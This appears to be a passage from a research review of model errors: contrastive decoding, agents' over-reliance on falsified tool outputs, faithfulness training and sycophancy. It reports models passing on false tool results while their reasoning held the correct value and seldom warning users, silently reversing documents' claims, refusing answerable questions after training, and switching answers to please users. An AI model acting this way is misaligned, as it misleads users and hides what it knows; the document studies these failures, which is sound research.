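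Two sham remedies that use no estimate of the prior did about as well as contrastive decoding. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt gave 87.6% accuracy on the MSCOCO questions with random absent objects. Changing the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close gave 89.6%, more than contrastive decoding achieved.

### Whether the correction finds the errors

A method could push towards "yes" overall and still push less when the object is absent. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested this with LLaVA-1.5 and 9,000 POPE questions. The model answered "yes" correctly to 3,453 of them and wrongly to 257. For each, the researchers measured how much the subtraction changed the lead of "yes" over "no".

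Visual contrastive decoding increased that lead by an average of 3.60 logits when the object was present and 3.32 when it was absent. It shifted 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes". Ranking the answers by the size of the shift separated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUC of 0.523, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.639 for instruction contrastive decoding and 0.691 for self-introspective decoding.

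Those two scores are above chance, but neither method produced a useful correction. Instruction contrastive decoding lowered the lead of "yes" by only 0.17 for absent objects, compared with a median lead of 3.16. Self-introspective decoding raised the lead for both present and absent objects, though by less for absent ones. The test was sensitive enough, because a shift that the researchers constructed from a probe for whether the object was present had an AUC of 0.885.

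They next replaced the subtraction with a single constant, added to the lead of "yes" on every question. The best constant gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for visual contrastive decoding and 85.89% for the best contrastive method. The researchers chose this constant using the same questions, which gives it an advantage. But a constant equal to the average change that visual contrastive decoding makes to this lead also did better than the method, at 86.48%, so varying the change from photo to photo made the answers less accurate.

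A constant helps because most of the model's errors are missed objects. It overlooked 1,047 of the 4,500 objects that were present and hallucinated 257 of the 4,500 that were absent. Any push towards "yes" recovers some of the missed ones. The AUC doesn't cover these missed objects, because it leaves out every question to which the model answered "no". The subtraction might be good at picking which of those answers to change, but the comparison with a constant suggests that it isn't.

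Yes/no questions are a narrow test, so Bendre and colleagues also had three models describe 500 photos. The table shows the share of descriptions that mentioned at least one object that was not in the photo. Both contrastive methods include the plausibility constraint.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
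| Sampling with self-introspective decoding | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best for every model. For Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, adding either subtraction to the constraint increased errors. This comparison does not isolate the effect of subtraction, because the contrastive methods also sampled their words and greedy decoding did not. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by using greedy decoding throughout. Visual contrastive decoding still raised the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 21.6% to 25.4%, and self-introspective decoding raised it to 24.9%.

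Bendre and colleagues then replaced the subtraction with random numbers of similar size, which did at least as well. In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, the error rate was 57.2% with visual contrastive decoding and 51.4% with the random numbers. For self-introspective decoding, the rates were 51.8% and 51.5%.

They conclude that the adjustments carry no information about hallucination. This is convincing for visual contrastive decoding but too strong for self-introspective decoding. Among the ten most probable candidates at each step, self-introspective decoding raised the logits of real objects by more than those of absent ones in all three models. In LLaVA-1.5, the logits of real objects rose by 0.51 on average, while those of absent ones fell by 0.19. The adjustments therefore met the condition for the method to help, but their effect was too weak or too inconsistent to improve on greedy decoding.

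### The case for better contrasts

Chen and colleagues argue that final scores hide differences between the methods. They showed models 2,000 photos and asked which one of five named objects was in each. They used the raw logits to calculate how much the subtraction added to the true object and to the four false ones. A method favoured the true object if that object gained more than the false ones did on average. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters.

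| Method | Favoured the true object | Accuracy at α = 1 | Accuracy at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

The original visual method usually shifted answers in the wrong direction, as the other critics found. AvisC almost always shifted them in the right direction, and a stronger shift improved its results further. Its advantage also held for the larger LLaVA-1.5, two versions of InstructBLIP and photos from two other datasets. So the failure of one way of weakening the image doesn't show that every contrastive method fails.

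But a weakened run with no information would also score well on this measure. Suppose the normal run gives the true object a logit of 5 and the others an average of 3, while the weakened run gives all five objects a 1. The subtraction adds 4 to the true object and an average of 2 to the rest. This favours the true object, but only by widening the existing gaps, as a lower temperature would. Since Chen and colleagues measured accuracy by sampling at a temperature of 1 and had no greedy baseline, such a method would appear to correct errors even if it left the model's first choice unchanged on every photo.

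AvisC's results on POPE fit this explanation. The table combines Chen and colleagues' figures for sampling and AvisC with Bendre and colleagues' figures for greedy decoding. Both sets of figures are for the same model and the same kind of questions.

| Decoding | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
| Sampling with AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |
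| Greedy decoding | 76.7% | 5.7% | 85.5% |

Chen and colleagues take the first two rows as evidence of genuine improvement because AvisC answered better about both present and absent objects. Greedy decoding improves both kinds of answer more, without subtracting anything, so on this test AvisC looks like a partial version of greedy decoding.

Chen and colleagues varied how well the false objects suited the scene, which provides another test of whether the prior matters. If AvisC works by removing the expectation that a scene creates, it should help most when the false objects are typical of that scene. Its accuracy gain was 14.5 points with typical objects and 15.5 points with random ones. Expectation did make the task harder, because accuracy before the subtraction was 59.1% with typical objects and 70.6% with random ones. AvisC removed none of this effect, as the gap between the two kinds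 of object was 11.5 points before the subtraction and 12.5 points after it.

AvisC did not help with longer descriptions either. On the captioning part of AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, 48.0% of its responses contained a hallucination, compared with 46.4% for ordinary sampling. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method changes the earlier wording of a description in ways that lead to later errors. In a separate experiment, they had models continue descriptions of 120 photos from either a plain opening or a more colourful one that named no extra objects. The share of continuations that mentioned an object missing from the photo was 20.0% after the plain opening and 31.7% after the colourful one. The share of object mentions that were wrong barely changed, from 23.7% to 24.1%, so the increase came mainly from the models naming more objects.

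Chen and colleagues could easily check whether AvisC corrects errors that greedy decoding makes. They already have the logits for all five options, so they could count how often the subtraction moves the true object into first place and how often it moves it out. If it moved the true object in much more often than out, the gain would be more than an effect of sampling.

### Stronger evidence from altered passages

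Context-aware decoding is less exposed to these problems, at least for questions about altered passages. Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding both with and without the subtraction, so a change from sampling to near-greedy output can't explain the gains. A general push towards "yes" can't explain them either, because the answers are names. The rule also has no plausibility constraint that could account for them.

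They also tested the original passages, where a model's memory should help instead of hurt. This test can show whether the subtraction removes the influence of memory or just makes models better at answering from a passage. The table shows the share of exactly matching answers for three of their eight models.

| Model | Original passage, ordinary | Original passage, subtracted | Altered passage, ordinary | Altered passage, subtracted |
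|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 23.8% | 34.0% | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| OPT 30B | 29.4% | 35.5% | 14.7% | 29.0% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 85.5% | 82.5% | 73.0% | 77.1% |

The subtraction raised LLaMA's score by 28 points on the altered passages and by 10 points on the originals. The gain on the originals has nothing to do with conflict, so the method evidently also helps LLaMA find or copy the answer. With ordinary decoding, LLaMA scored 14 points lower when the name was swapped. With the subtraction, it scored slightly higher on the altered passages than on the originals. The drop caused by swapping the name shrank or disappeared in all eight models.

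FLAN-T5 provides the clearest sign that the subtraction removes the prior. It got better on altered passages and worse on the originals, as would be expected if it relied less on memorized answers that are sometimes right. Shi and colleagues note that FLAN-T5 had seen this question dataset in training, so it probably had more relevant answers memorized. A constant push or a lower temperature probably would not produce these opposite changes.

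Shi and colleagues tested OPT models of various sizes and found that the gain on altered passages grew with model size. This agrees with Longpre and colleagues' finding that larger models relied more on memory. The gain on news summaries did not grow in this way.

Even here, a corrected answer doesn't prove that memory caused the original error. LLaMA failed on 76% of the original passages, where its memory had no reason to conflict with the text, so many of its failures must have other causes. Shi and colleagues counted only exact matches with the substitute name. They could also have counted how many corrected answers had previously been the original name, as in the memorization ratio. If most had been, the case for memory as the cause would be much stronger.

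The results for summaries are harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues sampled from the most probable words that together make up 90% of the probability, and Xu also sampled in every run. The subtraction tends to concentrate probability on fewer words, and that alone could make summaries more faithful. These experiments lack a comparison of greedy decoding with and without the subtraction on the same articles.

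*Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), describes later versions for text. One uses irrelevant passages in the weakened run instead of removing the passage. Another adapts the contrast to contexts that may be noisy or imperfect. This addresses a basic risk of the method, which strengthens the passage's influence even if the passage is wrong.

### What a useful test would contrast

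A similar experiment with images would compare ordinary and altered versions of the same pictures, using greedy decoding throughout. If the subtraction removes the prior, models should give fewer typical answers for the altered pictures and perhaps lose some accuracy on the ordinary ones. POPE cannot be used to test this, because its photos are unaltered and the correct answer is often the typical one.

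As with the missing fork, the weakened run should hide only the detail in question, here a dog's fifth leg. Removing the whole picture would also remove the dog, which is the reason to expect four legs. But a working system has no way to identify the unusual detail, so it can't create this contrast itself. Text is easier because the question usually names the subject, even when the passage is removed.

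Tool outputs are in some ways even better suited to the method, although none of these studies tried it on them. A tool's result has clear boundaries in the input, so software can remove it without changing the rest of the conversation. In Anthropic's example, the model calculated 491 and the tool returned 492. A weakened run without the tool's result should still favour 491, so subtracting its predictions would make the model more likely to report 492. An experiment could vary the number that the tool returns and compare contrastive decoding with greedy decoding.

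False claims of a complete review would be harder to correct this way. The evidence against such a claim is that some files appear nowhere in the record of tool calls. The claim might be just as probable without the record as with it. The two runs would then give it nearly the same logit, and the subtraction would make it less probable only if some more accurate statement had a higher logit with the record than without it.

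## When models trust the evidence too much

Methods that make models rely more on the evidence, such as contrastive decoding, are risky because models also make the opposite of a prior-driven error, repeating something false they have read even though they know the right answer. For example, an agent that knows who the German chancellor is may still name Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, because a search result lists him as chancellor.

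Models often trust the evidence too much, which they should rarely do if they simply gave their priors too much weight. One model can also make both errors. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 passages that agreed or disagreed with its own earlier answers. When they told it to answer from its own knowledge, it still relied on the passage, giving its earlier answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed but only 33.7% of the time when a plausible passage disagreed. When they told it to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage that disagreed than with a passage that agreed, probably because it relied on its memory.

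### Coherent falsehoods and crude edits

Early studies disagreed about whether models keep their answers from memory when shown false evidence, partly because the studies used different kinds of it. Xie and colleagues tested two kinds on the same models. First, they swapped a name in a correct text, so that a passage whose details fitted Washington called London the capital of the USA. Models often kept their original answer, and larger models did so more than smaller ones from the same family. They also had ChatGPT write new passages that supported the false answer throughout, and most models then switched. Given two such passages, GPT-4 kept its original answer only 8.9% of the time, excluding replies of "uncertain". Some of these switches were improvements, because GPT-4 had originally answered only about half of the questions correctly.

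When GPT-4 had one passage supporting its answer and one contradicting it, it kept its answer 65.4% of the time, and about 80% of the time for the most popular subjects. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It could also be sensible, since if the model's memory counts as a source, two sources support the answer and only one contradicts it.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both errors with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time when the document was wrong and its own answer was right, but kept its own answer only 4.1% of the time when the document was right and its own answer was wrong. Claude Opus made the first error less often, 31.3% of the time. The imbalance depends on the set-up, though. When Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to settle conflicts between its memory and a tool, it made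 both errors about equally often.

Newer models accept short false statements even more readily. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The models had known only 40% to 62% of the answers, so the false answer often didn't replace a correct one. But even when the prompt also reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it switched on 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly. The models may have treated the task as a reading exercise, where the right answer is whatever the sentence says.

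### False results from three tools

Trusting the evidence too much is harder to justify when an agent looks something up for a user, because the user normally wants to know what is true. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models three tools and secretly altered what the tools returned. The models answered 418 factual questions with web search, summarised papers and novels with a subagent's help, and solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code.

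The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the false content reached the agent and then appeared in its final answer. The override rate is the same share among questions the model could answer correctly without the tool. The table gives averages for the 14 models, with override rates for the subtlest change to each tool.

| Tool | What the researchers changed | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
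| Web search | Inserted a plausible wrong answer, such as a former chancellor | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Inserted an invented name or absurd value | 36.9% | – |
| Web search | Inserted the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the chancellor | 12.6% | – |
| Subagent | Replaced a main claim in a summary | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Subagent | Added a false claim to a summary | 27.3% | – |
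| Code | Changed a result by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code | Changed a result by a factor of about 2 to 101 | 24.5% | – |

People give agents tools to supply what the models don't know, so adoption alone is not a fault. The problem is the override rates. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named Albert II after reading altered search results. Stronger models had the same weakness. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the plausible wrong answers, and their override rates were between 33% and 40%.

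Errors from several tools can compound. Six models attempted tasks in which they used two tools to find a fact and then calculate with it. They got over 98% right when both tools were accurate and 20% to 26% right when both returned false results.

Real tools may do similar damage even when nobody has tampered with them. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that access to tools lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GPQA, a set of expert science questions, from 44.9% to 39.9%. They attribute the drop to search results overriding correct knowledge, though the drop alone doesn't establish the cause.

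For arithmetic, six models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers that came from the code tool, but only 1.8% of the same numbers when the user supplied them. The source made little difference for search results and summaries. The tool and user versions also differed in whether the model had a tool to use, so labeling a result as tool output may not explain the whole gap.

Trusting a code tool is usually reasonable. Suppose the tool is wrong once in 10,000 runs and the model alone is right 85% of the time. In a million problems, the model will be wrong and the tool right about 150,000 times, while the reverse will happen about 85 times. A model that always accepts the tool's answer will do very well, except in an experiment that makes the tool unreliable. The case for trusting the tool is weaker when the result looks wrong. The researchers reversed the sign of half the results, and agents adopted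 these less often. But they still adopted about half of the false results with the right sign, even on problems they could solve alone.

### Right answers in the reasoning

Some agents detected the problem but still passed on the false result. Full reasoning is available for two Qwen models. In the arithmetic runs where they adopted a false result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. Most models also made more tool calls when the results were false, which suggests they detected something odd.

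Across search and arithmetic, models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers where they adopted false content. Without Muse Glimmer 30B, the one model that warned users often, the share falls to 1.5%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's reasoning summaries mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of the search runs where it adopted false content, but its answers in those runs never warned the user.

This is the reverse of what happened in Anthropic's trace of Claude Opus 4.6, where the model reported its own answer of 491 although the tool had returned 492. In both cases the model had two answers and reported the wrong one for the task. Strong priors alone can explain the Claude case but not the Qwen runs, where the models had worked out the right value and still reported the tool's.

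### Attempts to make agents more sceptical

Yang and colleagues tested whether instructions could reduce adoption without making agents distrust accurate tools. One instruction told the agent to compare tool results with its own knowledge, another to verify conflicting results with more tool calls, and a third to disclose conflicts to the user. The table gives averages for six models. When the code results were correct, accuracy stayed at about 100% throughout.

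| Instruction | Search: accuracy with correct results | Search: adoption of false results | Subagent: accuracy with correct results | Subagent: adoption of false results | Code: adoption of false results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 68.1% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 90.9% | 67.6% | 63.7% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 94.2% | 70.0% | 69.9% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 93.3% | 72.0% | 66.4% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

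In search and summaries, the instruction to compare made agents less likely to accept incorrect results, but also less accurate when the results were correct. Verification did not have this drawback, presumably because another tool call gives the agent new information, while comparison only changes how much weight the agent gives to the information it already has.

Labeling search results by reliability helped little. Agents adopted 70.3% of the false answers when the label was "Low", 74.9% when it was "High", and 75.4% when there was no label. The fairest comparison is between "Low" and "High", because both versions also told the agent to consider the labels.

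Further training did no better. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B on search tasks in several ways:

- Imitating successful runs, including some that resisted false results, reduced adoption in Qwen by 4.5 points but raised it in the other two. All three became less accurate with correct results.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, reduced adoption by 1.1 to 4.7 points. Accuracy with correct results fell by 0.3 to 1.7 points.
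- Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers with both true and false results reduced adoption only in Qwen.

They also tried on-policy distillation, and every model they trained this way adopted more false results and became less accurate with correct ones.

After the first result from the code tool, probes on the models' hidden states separated true from false results with an AUC of at least 0.993 in all three models. Some of this separation may come from obvious signs, such as a number that should be positive but isn't. The researchers then pushed the hidden states in the direction associated with false results. A mild push made Qwen adopt fewer false results and answer more accurately, with no loss when the tool was right. The strongest push made all three models less accurate, even when the tool was right.

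### What tips the balance

Both errors depend on how strongly a model favours its own answer. In *ClashEval*, models followed the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject, for every 10-point increase in the probability of their own answer. Jeripity Venkata found a similar effect in conversations where the model had already answered and the user then presented a new source that disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on 95.3% of obscure facts and 71.7% of well-known ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so at nearly the same rate for both, 96.0% and 94.5%. A strong prior therefore makes most models less likely to accept false evidence, but more likely to repeat a memorised answer when a passage correctly contradicts it.

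Models are also more likely to reject a document when it differs greatly from their own answer. One document in *ClashEval* gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of a drug, and GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. GPT-4o accepted an altered version that gave 45 mg but rejected one that gave 300 mg. GPT-5.2 kept its own answer 71.8% of the time when the contradicting passage was implausible, roughly twice as often as when it was plausible. However, Sun and colleagues found that models did not strongly prefer the more plausible passages when the task was to answer only from the passage.

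Agents adopted invented names about three times as often as real answers to unrelated questions, so distance from the truth doesn't fully explain which wrong answers they adopt. An invented name at least fits a question about who was chancellor, while "11" does not. In pictures, a model can miss even a large departure from the normal, such as a dog's fifth leg, because it takes up too little of the image, so its plausibility may not affect the model's answer at all.

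The wording of the question had the largest effect in text. Jeripity Venkata showed models the same false sentence under two instructions. When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned of errors in the document, the rate fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 70.8% for DeepSeek V3. With altered pictures, the warning that Alzahrani and colleagues gave helped only a little, because an extra leg is still hard to count when the task is clear, while an answer in a sentence is easy to copy.

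Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage that contradicted what models knew helped them answer from the passage, without distracting them much when they were supposed to use their own knowledge. Adding an explanation of why the passage was right also helped them answer from it, but did more harm when they were supposed to use their own knowledge.

Larger models tend to rely more on what they know, which can help or hurt. Qwen3-30B adopted 81.9% of altered search results, compared with 75.7% for the larger Qwen3-235B. Gemma-4-12B adopted 61.4% of altered summaries, compared with 22.5% for Gemma-4-31B. However, the larger GPT-OSS model adopted slightly more false code results than the smaller one. Reasoning before answering lowered the adoption of false search results by about 18 percentage points in each of the two Qwen models. In the Llama 3.1 family, size and reasoning had the opposite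 effect when the task was to summarise a document.

### Training for faithfulness and its costs

Those summaries come from *Emergent Unfaithfulness* by Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026). They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what models believe in one version and conflicted with it in the other. They measured how much less often a model reported the claim faithfully when it conflicted. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for the 70B version, and it grew to 40.7 when the larger model reasoned first.

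Stored facts explain only part of this. When the researchers asked for a one-sentence answer from the document, the gap averaged 30.6 points for claims that were unsafe or socially sensitive and 9.5 for ordinary facts and mathematics. Models also failed in different ways. On sensitive documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to write 46.6% of the summaries and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, reversed it in 6.2% before DPO and 46.9% after. A refusal is unhelpful, but unlike a reversal, it doesn't mislead the reader about the document.

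Removing safety examples from the training data raised faithfulness on sensitive documents by 7.5 points after DPO but slightly lowered it for facts and mathematics. Zahraei and colleagues had more success when they rebuilt the DPO examples so that faithful summaries of conflicting documents were the preferred responses, which reduced the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Summaries can't show whether the model also became more likely to accept false claims, because a faithful summary should repeat a document's claims even when they are false.

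Training can also make a model too cautious. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) paired each question with two nearly identical passages, only one of which contained the answer. A faithful model should answer when given that passage and admit ignorance when given the other. Of 39 models, 35 were more prone to answer without enough information than to decline when they had it. In most model families, larger models were more likely to supply the correct answer from memory when the passage lacked it.

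The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward models for switching correctly. In one version, the passages with answers came from one dataset and those without came from another. Llama 3.1 8B apparently learned to recognise the datasets. On the dataset that had supplied only unanswerable questions, it declined 95.6% of the questions it could have answered.

Using both passages for every question worked much better. On questions that combine several facts, Llama answered without enough information 18.1% of the time, down from 56.6%, while its unnecessary refusals rose from 6.5% to 10.6%. In Qwen3-4B, answers without enough information fell from 32.9% to 15.8%, and unnecessary refusals fell from 25.8% to 16.0%. Training can therefore reduce one error without increasing the other if the examples teach the model what distinguishes the two cases.

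The same training made Llama more likely to follow passages that contradict real-world knowledge, raising its score on them from 29.6% to 47.0%. Following them was correct here, because the instructions were to answer only from the passage. But a model that also did this when a user wanted the truth would be easier to mislead.

Other training aims to strengthen correct memories. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a method that explores answers from both memory and retrieved text during reinforcement learning. It improved results by 22.9% over standard reinforcement learning when the retrieved passages were false, and performance remained strong when they were reliable. This is more encouraging than the findings on false search results, though the tasks and models differ.

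A correction that requires no training shows the trade-off most clearly. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question with and without the document. They ranked each answer's confidence against other answers of the same type, then kept the answer with the higher rank. The test had equal numbers of cases where only the document was right and cases where only the model's prior was right. The share of all cases in which GPT-4o wrongly followed the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while the share in which it wrongly kept its prior rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

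That is a clear gain in a test where the document is wrong half the time. Counting only these two errors, the correction would stop helping overall if the document were wrong in fewer than about a quarter of such conflicts. Documents from a search engine with good sources might well be wrong less often than that.

### Whether the same models are susceptible everywhere

No published study appears to have tested the same models on images, documents and tool outputs to see whether susceptibility in one setting predicts it in the others. The closest evidence comes from the study by Yang and colleagues, which used three tools that all return text. Correlations across the 14 models can be calculated from the published adoption rates for the subtlest changes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, the correlation is 0.64 between search and code, 0.16 between search and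 subagents, and −0.11 between subagents and code. Override rates show a similar pattern.

A general tendency to trust tools should have produced high correlations for all three pairs. Muse Glimmer 30B, for instance, adopted 67.7% of the false search results but only 4.9% of the false code results. The estimates are imprecise because there are only 14 models, many of them closely related. Still, they give little reason to expect a model's score with one kind of evidence to predict its score with a very different kind. GPT-5 nearly always miscounted the legs of altered animals, while the later GPT-5.5 accepted nearly every false sentence. If that contrast held within one model, no single weight on the prior could explain it.

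To test this properly, researchers could give at least 20 models that accept images and use tools the same set of altered facts in three forms. For a logo with an extra stripe, the model would see a picture, read a description or receive a count from a tool. It would then say how many stripes the source shows and how many the real logo has. Giving the usual number for the first question would be a prior-driven error, and giving the altered number for the second would be the opposite error. Researchers could also use unfamiliar logos to check whether the model can read the number at all.

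Each model would then have two error rates in each setting. Splitting one setting's questions in half and comparing the results would show how high a correlation between settings could be, given the noise. If models that made many prior-driven errors with pictures also made many with descriptions and tools, they would probably have a tendency that extends across settings. If those models also made few of the opposite errors, the tendency would look like a fixed preference for the prior. If the same models did badly on both kinds of question, their main problem would be failing to work out which source to use for each question.

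## How the pattern relates to sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user believes or wants. It can also lead a model away from the evidence when the user says something false about that evidence. Suppose someone uploads a photo of a five-legged dog and writes, "I think it has four legs." If the model answers "four", it may have followed the user, its prior that dogs have four legs, or both.

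### Training on human approval

The standard explanation for sycophancy is that it comes from training. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a preference model to predict those choices, and then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested this account on five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. They also leaned towards answers the user suggested and dropped correct answers when the user challenged them. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

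The researchers then had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers against the preference model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Human approval probably contributes to sycophancy, but these results don't rule out other causes.

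One such cause is present before any training on approval. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from base models to released assistants. They measured, in logits, the lead of a model's own answer over a wrong one and how much of that lead a claim in the prompt removes, which they call the "push". The answer can flip to the wrong one only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Claims reduced the lead even in the base models, and a professor's claim generally reduced it more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time".

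Giving in to an objection mostly came with later training. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every later version gave in more often than its base. Even this result doesn't fit the standard account neatly, because in the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only to imitate example answers gave in most often, and the preference training that followed made it give in less.

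Current models still follow users' false claims, some much more than others. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave multiple-choice questions to Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. When the user backed a different answer, Sonnet 5 switched 78% of the time and Opus 5 21%. In half of these cases the model's first answer was wrong and the user's was right, so the figures include useful corrections.

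The models switched about as often when the prompt specified that only a private grader would see the answer, which suggests that sycophancy didn't cause the switching. However, both versions of the prompt also specified that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have removed any reason to please the user.

### What each error overrides

In these text-only tests, the user's false claim conflicts with what the model has learned. A sycophantic model accepts the claim, whereas a model making a prior-driven error sticks to what it has learned. The sycophantic model is more like the agents that accepted a false search result even though they knew the right answer.

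Reporting what is typical and sycophancy look alike when the input contains evidence, such as a photo or a document, because either the model's prior or the user's claim can override that evidence. The prior comes from regularities stored in the weights, so it should favour the same answer whatever the user says. Sycophantic errors should change when the user claims a different answer and disappear when the user makes no claim.

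### Separating the two with a five-legged dog

*SWAY* (2026) defines sycophancy by a comparison that changes only the user's stance and keeps the content the same. The same idea can separate sycophancy from the prior. Researchers would use three prompts that each show a model the five-legged dog and ask how many legs it has. The user says nothing about the number in the first, says four in the second and says six in the third.

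| What the model follows | No claim | User says four | User says six |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture | Five | Five | Five |
| Only the prior | Four | Four | Four |
| The user, or the picture if there is no claim | Five | Four | Six |
| The user, or the prior if there is no claim | Four | Four | Six |

If the user says that a five-legged animal has four legs, three of these models give the same wrong answer. A claim of six legs separates a pure prior from sycophancy, because a model relying only on its prior would still answer four, while a sycophantic model would answer six. The last model makes both errors, provided that it can count five legs on an invented creature, which has no typical number of legs.

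Real models will often fall between these cases, and a strong prior can then mask sycophancy in their answers. Suppose that without a claim from the user, the logits are 6 for "four", 4 for "five" and 1 for "six", and that a claim adds 3 to the logit of the number it names. If the user says six, the logit for "six" rises to 4 and the model still answers "four". For the invented creature, the logits might be 2 for "four", 4 for "five" and 2 for "six". The same claim raises "six" to 5, and the model follows the user. To detect the user's influence in both cases, researchers should record the logits or sample many answers.

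They should also include a version that mentions six without endorsing it. Yao and colleagues found that the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim that the answer was B, so much of what looks like deference may be the effect of the model having just read that answer.

Sycophancy also depends on when the user makes a claim and how they word it. The assistants that Yao and colleagues tested followed "I think the answer is X" on 12% to 52% of questions when the user included it with the question, and on 61% to 100% when the user said it after they had answered. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 45 models to agree with one of two reasonable options, such as a name for a cat. Ending the sentence with "right?" made older models agree more and newer ones agree less.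 All 45 agreed more often when it ended with "maybe?" than when the question was neutral, by an average of 19.6 percentage points. A test that used only confident claims could therefore underestimate sycophancy in newer models.

Published experiments cover only parts of this design. The benchmark in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, for example, matches the version without a claim.

### Prompts that overstate a count

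*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the version in which the user says six. The researchers took photos in which three small VLMs had counted the objects correctly, then asked the models to describe more objects than the photo showed, such as four waterlilies in a photo of three. Waterlilies have no usual number, so a stored count can't explain the errors.

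When a photo showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true count. They repeated the false count they had been given in about 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. Above four objects, they repeated it in as many as 80% to 90% of cases, and the size of the exaggeration hardly mattered. For example, they readily described 59 cats in a photo of nine. The models were also less confident in their own counts above four, although the link between confidence and compliance was weak in LLaVA-OneVision. If the pattern carries over to legs, models will often agree with a user who says a five-legged creature has six.

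To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over all positions, which removes its information about particular words. They then did the same to the most influential heads together.

| Model | Heads removed | False count before | False count after | True count before | True count after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 10 | 42.6% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
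| Qwen2-VL | 3 | 56.5% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 10 | 64.1% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

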